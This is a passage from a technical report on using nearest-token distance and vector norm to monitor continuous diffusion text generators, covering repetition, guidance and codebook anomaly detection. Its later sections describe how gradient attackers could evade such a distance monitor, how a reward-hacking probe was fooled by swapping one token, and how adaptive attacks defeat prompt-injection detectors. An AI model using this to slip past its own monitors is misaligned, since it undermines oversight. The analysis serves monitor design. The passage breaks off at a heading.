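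With 32 directions applied only to the endpoint, agreement falls to 47.8% and the median margin turns negative. The margin is measured for the original token, so it is negative wherever another token ranks above it. Agreement below 50% therefore implies a negative median, so the two results are not independent evidence.

In a separate condition, Du and Ma applied the 32-direction compression at every denoising step, so each step built on vectors that were already damaged. The text collapsed, with 92.6% of word pairs repeating earlier ones. Word entropy was 3.87, compared with about 5.16 for normal output, which is equivalent to a drop from about 170 equally common words to 48 (own arithmetic). The generative perplexity was 7.53, which looks much better than ELF's usual score of about 24.

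The negative median margin comes from compressing the endpoint, and the repetition comes from compressing every step, so these results don't show that the repetitive text had low margins.

Neither result is a nearest-token distance, and such distances would be hard to interpret here. A vector restricted to 32 directions can hardly get close to token embeddings spread over 512 directions, so compression would probably increase the distance whether or not the text repeated itself. A fair test would compare repetitive and varied texts with the same amount of compression.

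The direction of the damage also affects how many tokens survive. When Du and Ma added random noise to ELF's finished vectors, 98.2% of the tokens survived. Moving the vectors equally far along the first principal direction of the generated vectors preserved only 64.0% of the tokens, and along the second, 44.1%.

### Too few steps and a different sampler

Stopping sampling too soon also damages the output. The original ELF model does badly with eight steps, but its developers also released a distilled student, which they trained to cover several of the original's steps in one. Du and Ma compared the two models and, separately, changed the original's sampler. The figures are averages over three runs of 256 texts each.

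| Model and sampler | Steps | 10th-percentile margin | Perplexity | Word entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, usual sampler | 8 | 0.67 | 89.90 | 5.35 |
| Distilled student | 8 | 7.39 | 21.87 | 5.03 |
| Original, usual sampler | 32 | 12.27 | 23.85 | 5.16 |
| Original, adjusted noise | 32 | 9.99 | 43.03 | 5.31 |
| Original, no added noise | 32 | 11.28 | 45.31 | 5.31 |

The eight-step comparison is the best evidence here that a margin can reveal bad output. At the 10th percentile, the original model's decoder favours its chosen token by only about 2 to 1, against about 1,600 to 1 for the student's (own arithmetic). The original's vectors probably also lie farther from the token embeddings, since eight steps are too few for the sampler to finish removing the noise, but Du and Ma use margin rather than distance for this comparison.

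The original's eight-step text has the highest word entropy in the table, so it isn't degenerate in the sense of repeating itself. Its high perplexity more likely reflects incoherence. The result therefore supports the claim about low confidence more than the claim about degenerate text.

Swapping ELF's usual sampler, which adds fresh noise at each step, for one without that noise nearly doubles perplexity, from 23.9 to 45.3, but lowers the margin only from 12.3 to 11.3. Even at the 10th percentile, the decoder favours its chosen token by about 80,000 to 1 (own arithmetic). The student's eight-step output has a lower margin than the output sampled without added noise, but less than half the perplexity, so no single margin threshold could separate the low-perplexity rows from the others.

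Perplexity may also exaggerate the harm done by the sampler swap. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two kinds of sampler over 64 steps. Without added noise, ELF's grammar score fell from 80.2 to 72.5, but repetition also fell, and the MAUVE score for similarity to human text rose from 23.6 to 29.5. Some of the increase in perplexity may therefore reflect greater variety.

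### Models trained only to decode

ELF's denoising network also does the decoding, and normally 20% of its training examples are for decoding. Du and Ma trained two models entirely on decoding for five passes over a collection of web text. They paired each with a model that started from the same weights but trained on the usual mixture of tasks.

They first tested the decoders on real text with noise added to its vectors. The table gives the 10th-percentile margin of the correct token, averaged over the two pairs.

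| Real text with added noise | Usual mixture | Decoding only |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 6.78 | 8.92 |
| News | −1.92 | 4.13 |
| Customer reviews | 3.27 | 7.07 |

The two models trained only on decoding failed to generate normal text from noise, even though they scored better on this measure. One produced repetitive text with a word entropy of 1.16 and a perplexity of 2.88, and the other produced no text. Text from the two normally trained models had word entropies of 5.05 and 5.18 and perplexities of about 35 and 37. In an earlier 50,000-step run, a decoding-only model generated essentially the same text 256 times, with a perplexity of 1.02.

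Margins on the models' own output did reflect the problem, since they were lower for the decoding-only model than for its partner at all five checkpoints in both pairs. A monitor needs to measure margins on generated vectors, because margins on corrupted real text can be highest for a model that can't generate.

Du and Ma expected the collapse because these models never learned to denoise. Repetition in a properly trained model might not come with low margins. Models with 20%, 50% and 80% decoding all produced varied text. Their margins on noisy web text rose from 6.77 to 7.71 to 8.50, but average perplexity improved from 30.1 to 26.8 and then worsened to 31.5 (averages calculated for this report).

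Swapping decoders helped locate the fault. After two passes of training, Du and Ma gave the decoding-only models' vectors to the normally trained decoders. This could turn empty output into text, but the word entropy was only 0.009 for one pair and 0.539 for the other. Given normal vectors, the decoding-only decoders matched about 97% of the normal decoders' choices. The generated vectors had therefore lost most of their variety.

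### Self-conditioning and repetition

ELF can also repeat itself when it hasn't been deliberately broken, and self-conditioning is a major cause. Self-conditioning gives the denoiser its previous estimate as an extra input, so it can revise that estimate at each step instead of starting again. During training, the extra input is sometimes blank and sometimes an estimate that the network has just made. *Continuous diffusion language models* notes that almost all continuous text models use self-conditioning because it improves performance so much, although it probably biases their output in ways that are hard to understand.

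Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of feeding the estimate back by first multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1, leaving everything else unchanged. They measured repetition as the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared in the same text. They counted a text as repetitive if this share exceeded 1.92%, a level that 95% of BBC news articles stay below. The grammar score is a classifier's average probability that a sentence is acceptable, expressed as a percentage.

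| Feedback strength | Repeated four-word sequences | Repetitive texts | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0% | 52.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.42% | 2.2% | 59.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.55% | 21.6% | 67.5 |
| 0.6 | 4.62% | 69.1% | 73.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.76% | 86.3% | 77.1 |
| 1 | 7.22% | 88.7% | 79.8 |

Repetition rises steadily with feedback strength, and a model trained without self-conditioning produces very little of it. Since only the feedback changes between the rows, this is good evidence that feedback causes the repetition. Turning the feedback off isn't an attractive fix, though, because it makes the grammar much worse.

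To explain the repetition, Zhang and colleagues average the estimate over all positions in the text and call the result u_k at step k. They model the feedback as a loop that settles towards a fixed value u_∞:

u_k − u_∞ = Σ μ_iᵏ c_i v_i.

Here the v_i are perpendicular directions, c_i is the starting deviation along v_i, and each pass through the loop multiplies that deviation by μ_i, which is below 1. The deviation along the direction with the largest μ_i fades most slowly and eventually dominates. If that μ_i is three times the next largest, five passes increase the ratio between the two deviations by a factor of 243 (own arithmetic).

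In ELF, the ratio of the two largest factors rose from 1.00 at 40% of the way through sampling to 3.04 at 80%, while repetition in the decoded estimates rose from 3.2% to 11.6%. Texts whose feedback lay farther along the dominant direction tended to be more repetitive. The equation is a simplified local model, but an intervention supports the idea that a direction in the feedback matters.

Zhang and colleagues generated 4,096 texts and subtracted the average feedback of the least repetitive quarter from that of the most repetitive quarter. The difference was a repetition direction, similar but not identical to the dominant direction in the loop. Removing a fixed amount of it from the feedback at each step reduced repetition from 7.28% to 4.48% and left grammar almost unchanged. In a comparison with controls, using a random direction instead increased repetition from 7.22% to 8.62%, and using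 a direction calculated from shuffled repetition labels increased it to 7.82%. The method also worsened the MAUVE score, which fell from 23.6 to 19.7.

The study measured position along a direction, not distance to the nearest token embedding. Two vectors can be equally far from their tokens but lie on opposite sides along the repetition direction. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the association with repetition doesn't validate a detector. Their method reduced repetition in LangFlow and Plaid as well. Both models have one embedding per token, so someone could measure the nearest-token distance directly in either model.

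Results from longer sampling runs suggest that the distance might fall as repetition gets worse. In ELF, repetition was 2.17% with 32 steps, about 7.2% with 64 and 15.29% with 128. Du and Ma found that ELF reached a 10th-percentile margin of 8 about 85% of the way through a 32-step run, but only 73% of the way through a 64-step run. More steps therefore led to both earlier confidence and more repetition. If distance falls as margin rises, a monitor would be less likely to raise an alarm in the longer, more repetitive runs.

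### Why a repeated word can have a distance of zero

The nearest-token distance is calculated separately at each position, but repetition depends on how tokens at different positions relate. Any sequence of tokens, however bad, can come from vectors whose nearest-token distance is zero.

In the three-token example, a generator could output (1, 0) at every position, which would round to "tea tea tea tea" with a distance of zero throughout. If the model produced a more varied text but gave "tea" a probability of 0.7 and "coffee" 0.3 at one position, the distance there would be 0.27. The monitor would rank the varied text as more suspicious.

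If most loops had smaller distances than normal text, the monitor's AUROC for repetitive text would fall below 0.5. Raising an alarm for small distances instead wouldn't solve the problem, because a good sentence made of predictable words would also have small distances.

The argument proves only that a small distance can't rule out repetition. Only experiments can show how often real generators loop with high confidence, and the decoding-only models show that collapsed output can also have relatively low margins. Some positions may be uncertain even in ordinary repetitive text. One of Zhang and colleagues' samples repeats "button on the top" eight times but also contains malformed words such as "Distribuates" and "Customate". A large distance might flag those words without detecting the repetition around them.

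### Perplexity and direct checks

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, use a standard identity to explain why repetitive text can get such good perplexity scores. For texts of L tokens from a generator G and a scoring model R,

log perplexity = [H(G) + KL(G‖R)] / L,

where H(G) is the entropy of the generator's whole output. The second term rewards output that resembles what the scoring model would write, but the first rewards a lack of variety. The lowest possible perplexity comes from always producing the single text that the scoring model considers most likely.

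Franca and Tong demonstrated the problem with generators that need no training. One cycles through the 400 most common tokens in a fixed order, producing the same meaningless text every time. Its perplexity is 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text. Its word entropy is 5.93, higher than the 5.48 of real text, so checking entropy, a common safeguard, doesn't catch it either. Counting repeated sequences would, because about 61% of the four-token sequences in a 1,024-token text would be repeats (own calculation).

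Changing the decoder can also lower perplexity. Du and Ma trained a small replacement decoder on ELF's finished vectors. It reached a perplexity of 16.29, compared with 18.25 for the native decoder, but matched the native decoder's token choices only 73.7% of the time. Both decoders received the same vectors, so the nearest-token distances were identical and couldn't have shown which text was better.

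Word entropy and repetition rate need only the finished text, but each misses some failures. Word entropy detected the collapse under compression but not the poor eight-step text, where a margin or distance might help. Neither check detects a model whose texts are each varied internally but similar to one another. Franca and Tong found this in CoBit-M, which generates text through binary codes. It had the lowest perplexity of any trained model they tested on web text, at 19.3, and a normal word entropy of 5.39. But its Self-BLEU, which measures overlap between different texts, was 0.545, compared with 0.050 for real text.

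A direct repetition check can work before generation ends. Zhang and colleagues decoded ELF's estimates halfway through sampling and turned off the feedback for texts in which more than 5% of four-token sequences were repeats. Final repetition fell from 7.22% to 2.27%, but the grammar score also fell, from 79.8 to 67.2. The check needed one extra decoder pass and did not measure distance to the embedding table.

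## Vectors produced by optimisation or attack

In the experiments described so far, unusual vectors were a by-product of training or sampling. An optimiser can produce them directly, by changing a vector's coordinates to maximise a score. A search over tokens can only return a row of the embedding table, but a gradient search can change the coordinates freely. It repeatedly moves the vector a small step in the direction that raises the score fastest. Unless the score rewards closeness to a token, nothing brings the vector back towards a row of the table.

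Suppose the score in the three-token example is the sum of a vector's two coordinates. "Tea" scores 1, "coffee" 1.4 and "gravel" −1, so a search over tokens returns "coffee". A gradient search that starts at "coffee" and moves 2 units reaches (2.01, 2.21), which scores 4.23. The nearest token is still "coffee", so rounding to it returns the score to 1.4 (own arithmetic).

Training gives little control over what a network does at such points. An ordinary language model looks up the embedding of every input token, so it is trained only on rows of the embedding table. Two networks could give the same outputs for every possible text but different outputs for vectors between those rows. A denoiser's training covers more of its input space because the inputs contain noise, but it still leaves out vectors that the noising process would almost never produce.

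The search is also easier when it isn't restricted to the vocabulary. *MEMSAD* (2026), which studies malicious entries in the memory of AI agents, considers the smallest change to a vector that meets a given similarity target. A computer can find that change in polynomial time within any region where the network behaves linearly. The difficulty comes from requiring the result to correspond to actual tokens.

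### Steering with a classifier

Developers use the same kind of search for harmless purposes. Li and colleagues steered Diffusion-LM towards a wanted attribute, such as a particular sentence structure, with a classifier that they had trained on noisy vectors. At each denoising step, the sampler makes three gradient updates to increase

λ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t) + log p(c | x_{t−1}),

where c is the attribute. The classifier supplies the second term. The first comes from the diffusion model and favours vectors that the model would have produced anyway. Li and colleagues found it instrumental for fluent text.

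The first term penalises distance from the model's own prediction, not from the embedding table. The model's distribution for the next state is Gaussian. If its standard deviation is σ in each coordinate, a classifier gradient of constant size g balances the penalty at a displacement of σ²g/λ (own arithmetic). Halving λ therefore doubles the displacement, but the displacement shrinks as σ falls towards the end of sampling, so a strongly steered vector could still finish close to a token.

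Steering didn't have a consistent effect on fluency. With a single target for the content of a restaurant review, Diffusion-LM succeeded 81.2% of the time and had a fluency score of 2.55 (lower is better). Adding a target for the sentence's grammatical structure worsened the score to 5.92, compared with 3.71 for the structure target alone. But combining the content target with a sequence of parts of speech gave 3.46, which was better than the 5.16 for parts of speech alone. Li and colleagues didn't measure how far steering moved the vectors from the embedding table.

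### Distance under stronger guidance

*Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* did measure the nearest-token distance, for a method that needs no classifier. Its model paraphrases questions from the website Quora. Classifier-free guidance runs the network twice at each step, once with the original question and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = u + s(c − u),

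where u is the prediction without the question, c is the prediction with it, and s is the guidance strength. Setting s to 1 gives ordinary sampling.

The study averaged the distance over the whole test set at each of 20 steps. In ordinary sampling, the distance shrank towards the end. With the strength s fixed at 2.5, it stayed relatively high. A third version started with s at 4 and reduced s steadily, and the final distance was as low as in ordinary sampling.

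These distances don't rank the versions by quality. The researchers chose 2.5 and 4 because those values gave the highest BLEU scores for their respective methods. Fixed guidance therefore produced better paraphrases than ordinary sampling, at a larger distance. Decreasing guidance reached a higher peak score than fixed guidance, at a smaller distance. A monitor with a threshold between the distance for fixed guidance and the distances for the other two would have flagged fixed guidance and passed ordinary sampling, which produced the worst paraphrases.

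The study attributes the large distance to amplified error. Late in sampling, both predictions usually lie close to the same token. If their errors are independent and equally large, guidance multiplies the error by √(s² + (s − 1)²). For s = 2.5 this factor is about 2.9 (own arithmetic), so the distance nearly triples even though the predictions agree on the token.

Some evidence for the monitor comes from a comparison of clamping (replacing a vector with the nearest token embedding) before and after guidance. Clamping both predictions before applying guidance gave a strictly better trade-off between quality and diversity than clamping the guided result. According to the study, guided vectors often lie so far from any token that clamping changes them unpredictably. If both predictions are first clamped to the same token, the guided vector lies exactly on that token at any guidance strength.

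Guidance also breaks the earlier proof that a large distance means spread-out probability, because the proof needs a weighted average with no negative weights. Lee and colleagues describe autoguidance for their one-hot flow, which pushes a model's prediction away from that of a weaker model. Suppose the weak model gives two tokens probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) and the strong model gives (0.9, 0.1). Starting from the weak prediction and doubling the difference produces (1.2, −0.2), which lies 0.28 from the first token, compared with 0.14 for the strong prediction (own arithmetic). The guided vector gives more weight to the first token but is farther from it.

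Lee and colleagues also steer with a reward function. The flow map jumps from an unfinished state to the end of the run, the reward function scores the result, and the sampler moves the unfinished state along the gradient of that score. The final jump outputs a list of probabilities, so its result is on the simplex no matter how far the reward has moved the earlier states. A monitor that measured only that result would not detect a large move.

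Pushing predictions away from where the model would have put them can improve text. In *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026) attached a small, weak predictor to an early layer of a frozen model and steered away from its output. For the largest ELF model, generative perplexity fell from 38 to 23 at the same word entropy of 5.40. When they instead used earlier checkpoints of the main model as the weak predictor, only those from an initial, highly repetitive phase of training worked, and all the later ones made generation collapse. Dilip and colleagues also note that guidance shifts a model away from its trained distribution and amplifies errors in the final decoding step, so they added a term for those errors when they used guided models to score multiple-choice answers.

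Too much guidance can also make text much worse without any vector moving away from the token embeddings. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) tested guidance in a masked diffusion model, which generates no vectors whose distance could be measured. On all seven tasks, perplexity was lowest at a guidance weight of 0.5. At a weight of 4, it was between 3.6 and 11.2 times as high.

*Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) found that as guidance strength increases in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average norm of the generated vectors rises and the images become oversaturated. The paper also proves that guidance makes samples more likely to move to the outer regions of the distribution. *Human-Aligned Generative Perception* (2025) reports that guidance strengths above 10 often push values far outside their normal range, and it limits every coordinate to between −5 and 5. Image vectors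 have no token embeddings to be compared with, but these results suggest that anyone who steers a text generator should record norm drift as well as distance to the nearest token embedding.

### Projecting every step onto the table

Some early work on steering forced the optimised vectors to be token embeddings. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, generated text from a frozen GPT-2 by adjusting the vectors of a whole passage at once. Their method, MuCoLa, assigns each passage an energy, which is low if GPT-2 gives the text a high probability and the text meets the user's constraints. Each update follows the gradient towards lower energy, adds random noise, and then replaces every vector with the nearest row of the embedding table.

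Kumar and colleagues say they use the projection "to prevent adversarial solutions". In preliminary experiments without it, most low-energy solutions were garbled text. GPT-2 had therefore rated the vectors as likely text even though their nearest tokens made no sense. This is the most direct link between optimised vectors and bad text in this literature, but it appears only in a footnote, with no figures. They also did not compare the distances of garbled and readable solutions.

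With projection, the method worked well on short texts. GPT-2 alone produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52.0% of harmless prompts. MuCoLa reduced this to 8.8%, while perplexity rose only from 25.5 to 29.9. But in a separate test with 50-token outputs, many texts ended in repetition, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the high probability language models give to repeated sequences. Every vector in those texts was a row of the embedding table, so the nearest-token distance was zero throughout.

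Projection can also make the search inefficient, because it undoes any update that doesn't move the vector more than halfway to another token. In the three-token example, projection returns any vector that has moved less than 0.45 from "tea" to "tea" (own arithmetic).

*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) removes the projection and uses the gradient to choose directly among tokens. It also reports that a penalty based on Euclidean distance often failed on GPT-2 because large deviations in a few coordinates disrupted the choice of tokens. Other distance measures solved the problem. The paper suggests that the unusual geometry of the embedding space is responsible. The same few coordinates could dominate a distance monitor that used GPT-2's embedding table.

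### Learned vectors that grow too long

The best measurements of norm drift come from image generation. Textual Inversion teaches an image model a new word, such as a name for the user's dog, from a few photographs. An optimiser adjusts a single input vector until the frozen model reproduces the photographed subject. Users then combine the new word with ordinary words, for example to request a painting of the dog wearing a santa hat.

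*Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that these learned vectors often have norms above 20, while vocabulary embeddings have norms of about 0.4. A vector with a norm above 20 is at least 19.6 from any token embedding with norm 0.4, while two such embeddings are at most 0.8 apart (own arithmetic). Either a norm check or a distance check would easily detect such a vector.

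The model's text encoder adds a vector for the word's position in the prompt and then normalises the sum, so if a word vector is fifty times too long, its position counts for roughly a fiftieth as much. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to recover the position after the first normalisation. It was right every time for ordinary tokens but almost never for the long learned vectors. Later layers also make updates of limited size, which barely change the direction of a very long vector. The average change of direction per layer was 21.3° for standard Textual Inversion and 33.5° for their corrected version. Because the new word takes in less of its context, the image may show the dog but omit the hat.

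Kim and colleagues tried two corrections. One rescales a finished vector to the average norm of the vocabulary. The other, Directional Textual Inversion, fixes the norm at that average from the start and optimises only the direction, with a mild pull towards a related word such as "dog". In each table cell, the first figure measures how similar the image is to the photographed subject, and the second measures how well the image matches the prompt. Higher is better for both.

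| Vector | SDXL | SANA, 1.6 billion parameters | SANA, 4.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Textual Inversion | 0.561 / 0.292 | 0.480 / 0.621 | 0.446 / 0.646 |
| Rescaled afterwards | 0.243 / 0.466 | 0.253 / 0.655 | 0.287 / 0.548 |
| Direction only | 0.450 / 0.522 | 0.479 / 0.744 | 0.452 / 0.757 |

Rescaling the vector after optimisation improved the match to the prompt on two models and worsened it on the third, and it reduced similarity to the subject on all three. Holding the norm fixed during optimisation gave the best match to the prompt on all three models and substantially reduced similarity only on SDXL. The norm therefore matters during optimisation, and restoring it afterwards doesn't correct a direction found for a much longer vector.

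On SDXL, the overlong vectors also reproduced the subject best. A monitor that flagged them would correctly identify vectors that cause the model to ignore the rest of the prompt, but would be misleading as a warning that the model will fail to depict the subject.

### Separate scores for direction and length

Euclidean distance combines direction and length in a single number. If θ is the angle between a vector x and a token embedding e, then

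‖x − e‖² = (‖x‖ − ‖e‖)² + 2‖x‖‖e‖(1 − cos θ).

For a vector of length 20 and a token of length 0.4, the distance is 19.6 if they point the same way and 20.0 if they are perpendicular (own arithmetic). A large distance therefore shows that the vector is too long, but it depends very little on whether the vector points at a token. It would be more informative to report two scores, the vector's norm relative to the vocabulary's usual range and its cosine similarity to the closest token by direction.

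Direction is also a better guide to meaning than Euclidean distance in these models. In one text encoder, the nearest neighbours of "apple" by cosine similarity are "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg", while those by Euclidean distance include fragments such as "altrin" and "heartnews". Euclidean distance does worse partly because short vectors are close to everything. For example, a token of length 0.4 is 0.45 from a perpendicular token of length 0.2, but 0.47 from a related token of length 0.4 with a cosine similarity of 0.3 (own arithmetic).

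A norm within the vocabulary's range doesn't guarantee good results. When Kim and colleagues fixed the norm at the smallest in the vocabulary, SDXL scored 0.030 for the subject and 0.074 for the prompt. With a norm of 5, far outside the range, those scores rose to 0.383 and 0.373. A norm check should therefore compare a vector's norm with those of typical tokens, not only with the extremes.

These vectors are optimised inputs to an image model, not outputs of a text generator, and they are not rounded to tokens. They show how far an unconstrained optimiser can move from the token embeddings, but not how often a continuous text generator produces such vectors without an optimiser.

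### Detectors for manipulated vectors

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that uses nearest-token distance or norm to detect manipulated vectors in a text generator, so there is no AUROC, false-alarm rate or baseline comparison to report for the adversarial claim.

The most closely related detector looks for tampered models instead of tampered vectors. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tests whether a classifier contains a planted backdoor that makes it choose a particular class when a hidden trigger is present. The defender uses gradient descent to find vectors that push inputs from other classes towards that class when appended to them. An extra term discourages vectors that merely imitate the class's normal features. If this works unusually well for one class, the detector reports a backdoor. Its score is the difference between class probabilities and doesn't depend on the vectors' distance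 from real tokens.

Ordinary tokens always have a distance of zero, so detecting attacks made of them requires other evidence. *RTD-Guard* (2026) uses a pretrained network to estimate how likely each word in a text is to be a replacement. It then masks the most suspicious words and flags the text as adversarial if the target classifier's confidence changes by a large amount. This tests whether the words fit their context, which nearest-token distance doesn't measure.

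Measuring the distance between whole prompts may also miss some attacks. In *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, Mashaido and Das (2026) studied prompts disguised with look-alike letters, invisible characters and stray punctuation, and found that some had embeddings among those of clean prompts. *MEMSAD* likewise identifies synonym replacement as a remaining gap in its detector.

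### An attacker who knows about the monitor

An attacker who can insert vectors directly doesn't have to move them far from the embedding table. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared the changes that gradient-based attackers typically make with the spacing of the 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, measuring distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate. The median gap between a token and its nearest neighbour was 0.106, and the changes were between 0.001 and 0.002, or 1–2% of that gap. A continuous generator's ordinary rounding errors could easily be larger than these changes, in which case a distance monitor would rate the manipulated vector as safer than normal output.

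A distance threshold τ could still limit the damage if the next network receives the vectors without rounding. If that network's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in its input, replacing a token's embedding with a vector within τ of it changes the output by at most Lτ, so a small τ restricts the attacker. But τ has to be above the distances in normal output, and guidance can make those distances large.

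False alarms make this compromise harder. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of good positions would flag about ten positions in a good text of 1,024 tokens. If one text in 10,000 were an attack, a monitor that judged whole texts, caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of good texts would still raise about 100 false alarms for each attack it caught (own arithmetic).

Results on known attacks are also weak evidence of how a detector will perform against attackers who adapt. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested detectors for malicious instructions hidden in prompts, and found that their apparent effectiveness can vary significantly between existing attacks and attacks designed to evade them. Those detectors examine text, but the same problem applies to a distance monitor, because an attacker can include the distance in the score that the optimiser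 improves.

Rounding a vector to its nearest token removes the distance that could reveal an attack, but it also disables some attacks. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that the gap between an optimised vector and its nearest tokens is often large enough that rounding breaks the attack. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) had a similar result with a probe that estimates whether an AI agent has cheated on a task. Vectors optimised to raise the probe's score became near-gibberish when rounded, and they no longer scored highly. However, a search restricted to ordinary tokens succeeded, and replacing a single token raised the estimated probability of cheating from 0.003 to 0.877.

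Rounding resets every distance to zero, so only whoever runs the generator can apply the monitor. Someone who receives only the final text can't use it to tell normal sampling from an attack.

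## Labelled tests of the same measure in speech, images and sensor data

Researchers have tested this measure directly on speech, images and machine sensor data, but not yet on continuous text generators. They measured how far a vector lies from a fixed list of vectors and compared that distance with human ratings or labelled anomalies. The distance did well in some tests and badly in others.

### Codebooks and quantisation error

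These studies use vector-quantised autoencoders, or VQ-VAEs. An encoder network turns part of an input, such as a short stretch of speech or a patch of an image, into a vector z. The model replaces z with the nearest entry e in a codebook, a learned list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand vectors. A decoder rebuilds an approximation of the input from the chosen entries. The distance from z to e, called the quantisation error, corresponds to the nearest-token distance, with the codebook in place of the embedding table.

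Training usually minimises

reconstruction error + ‖z̄ − e‖² + β‖z − ē‖²,

where a bar marks a quantity that the update treats as fixed. The term in the middle moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the last term moves the encoder's output towards the entry. Training therefore keeps ordinary inputs close to the codebook. Nothing does the same for an input unlike the training data, so its vector should lie farther away. *Contributions to Label-Efficient Learning in Computer Vision and Remote Sensing* (2025) gives this reasoning for using the distance to find anomalies.

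The reasoning depends on the training data containing few anomalies. In *Robust Vector Quantized-Variational Autoencoder* (Lai, Zou and Lerman, 2022), a standard VQ-VAE trained on a set of faces, 5% of them masked, generated more masked than unmasked faces in a sample of ten. If a codebook represents masks this well, the distance from a masked face to the nearest entry would probably also be small.

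### Rating speech against clean speech

The best result for codebook distance comes from speech. Fu, Hung and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Speech Quality Estimation and Enhancement Using Only Clean Speech*, trained a VQ-VAE on 460 hours of clean recordings, with a codebook of 2,048 entries in 32 dimensions. Their measure, VQScore, is the average cosine similarity between each frame's vector z_t and its codebook entry e_t:

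VQScore = (1/T) Σ cos(z_t, e_t),

where T is the number of frames. Noise or distortion should move the vectors away from the entries and lower the score.

They compared the scores with human quality ratings on four sets of recordings. Two of the sets, COSINE and VOiCES, had 200 clips each. COSINE contains speech recorded through close and more distant microphones, and VOiCES contains reverberant and filtered speech. The other two sets, from the company Tencent, had 250 clips each of Chinese speech, one with reverberation and the other with artificial damage such as background noise, clipping and lost packets.

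The table gives the correlation with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The signs of the Euclidean figures are reversed, so a positive number always means agreement with the listeners.

| Measure | Tencent, reverberant | Tencent, other damage | COSINE | VOiCES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook, cosine (VQScore) | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Codebook, Euclidean | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
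| Reconstruction, cosine | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Reconstruction, Euclidean | 0.01 | −0.49 | −0.03 | −0.18 |
| SpeechLMScore | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| DNSMOS | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.82 |

VQScore outperformed DNSMOS, a model trained on human ratings, on two of the four sets. Codebook distance also outperformed reconstruction error on every set, whichever way Fu and colleagues measured it. They suggest that the codebook represents speech at a high level, similar to a list of speech sounds, so distances to it match what listeners notice.

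Cosine similarity did better than Euclidean distance on all four sets, though only slightly on VOiCES. Fu and colleagues chose it because it ignores differences in volume, so loud and quiet versions of a vowel can share a codebook entry.

VQScore isn't entirely independent of human ratings, because Fu and colleagues used DNSMOS to choose the codebook size and stopped training when VQScore agreed best with DNSMOS on a separate validation set. On that set, VQScore correlated at 0.88 with DNSMOS's rating of background noise but only at 0.56 with its rating of the speech itself, so it seems to detect noise better than distortion.

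The ratings also apply to whole clips. A clip's average score can be low even if the score doesn't identify the damaged frames, whereas a monitor for text would have to identify individual tokens. When Fu and colleagues tested individual frames, they used reconstruction error, which had correlated better with noise levels in preliminary experiments. Its correlation with each frame's true noise level averaged 0.79, compared with 0.72 for a supervised method.

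A limited search found no later study that retests VQScore. Ogg, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Speech Quality Assessment (S3QA)*, also use a distance between vectors, but without a codebook. They measure the distance between clean and degraded versions of the same recording and train a model to predict it.

### Defects, animals and burnt land

In images, codebook distance can map where an anomaly might be, because each part of the picture has its own vector. *Contributions to Label-Efficient Learning in Computer Vision and Remote Sensing* tested such a map on MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured objects and materials with labelled defects. Reconstruction similarity alone identified defective pixels with an average AUROC of 0.90, and multiplying it by the distance map raised the average to 0.92. The score improved in 11 of the 15 categories, by at most 0.05, and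 didn't fall in any. This suggests that distance adds some information, but the comparison doesn't include distance alone.

In *Weakly Supervised Marine Animal Detection from Remote Sensing Images*, Pham, Gangloff and Lefèvre (2023) combined the two maps to find animals in aerial photographs of the sea. On the noisier of their two datasets, they kept a region from the reconstruction map only if the distance map also marked part of it. Their F1-scores, which balance missed animals against false alarms, were 0.64 and 0.73, compared with 0.53 and 0.57 for the best competing methods. In one example with heavy sun glare, the distance map missed the animals and the system found nothing. This study doesn't test distance alone either.

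In *Burnt area extraction from high-resolution satellite images based on anomaly detection* (2023), Narvaez Luces, Pham and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE on a satellite image of an area near Segovia, Spain, taken before a wildfire. They then used codebook distance to find burnt land in an image taken after that fire and in another taken after a fire at Kalamos, Greece. Precision is the share of the flagged area that had burnt, and recall is the share of the burnt area that the method flagged.

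| Image | Precision | Recall | F1-score | F1-score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segovia | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Kalamos | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

In the Segovia image, the distance measure flagged most of the burnt land, but nearly four fifths of the flagged area had not burnt. Narvaez Luces and colleagues attribute the weaker result partly to cloud, which was absent from the training data. The measure flags unfamiliar land cover, so it flagged cloud as well as burnt land. Filters based on vegetation, water and brightness removed many of the false alarms, but they relied on separate knowledge of what burnt land looks like.

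Distance alone worked better here than distance combined with reconstruction, though the MVTec result might suggest the opposite. Narvaez Luces and colleagues think the best use of the distance may depend on the kind of anomaly. Other detectors with a codebook don't use the distance as a score. *VQ-VAD* (2026), which detects abnormal human movement in video, learns a codebook of normal motion but flags frames by their reconstruction error.

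### A change of welding joint

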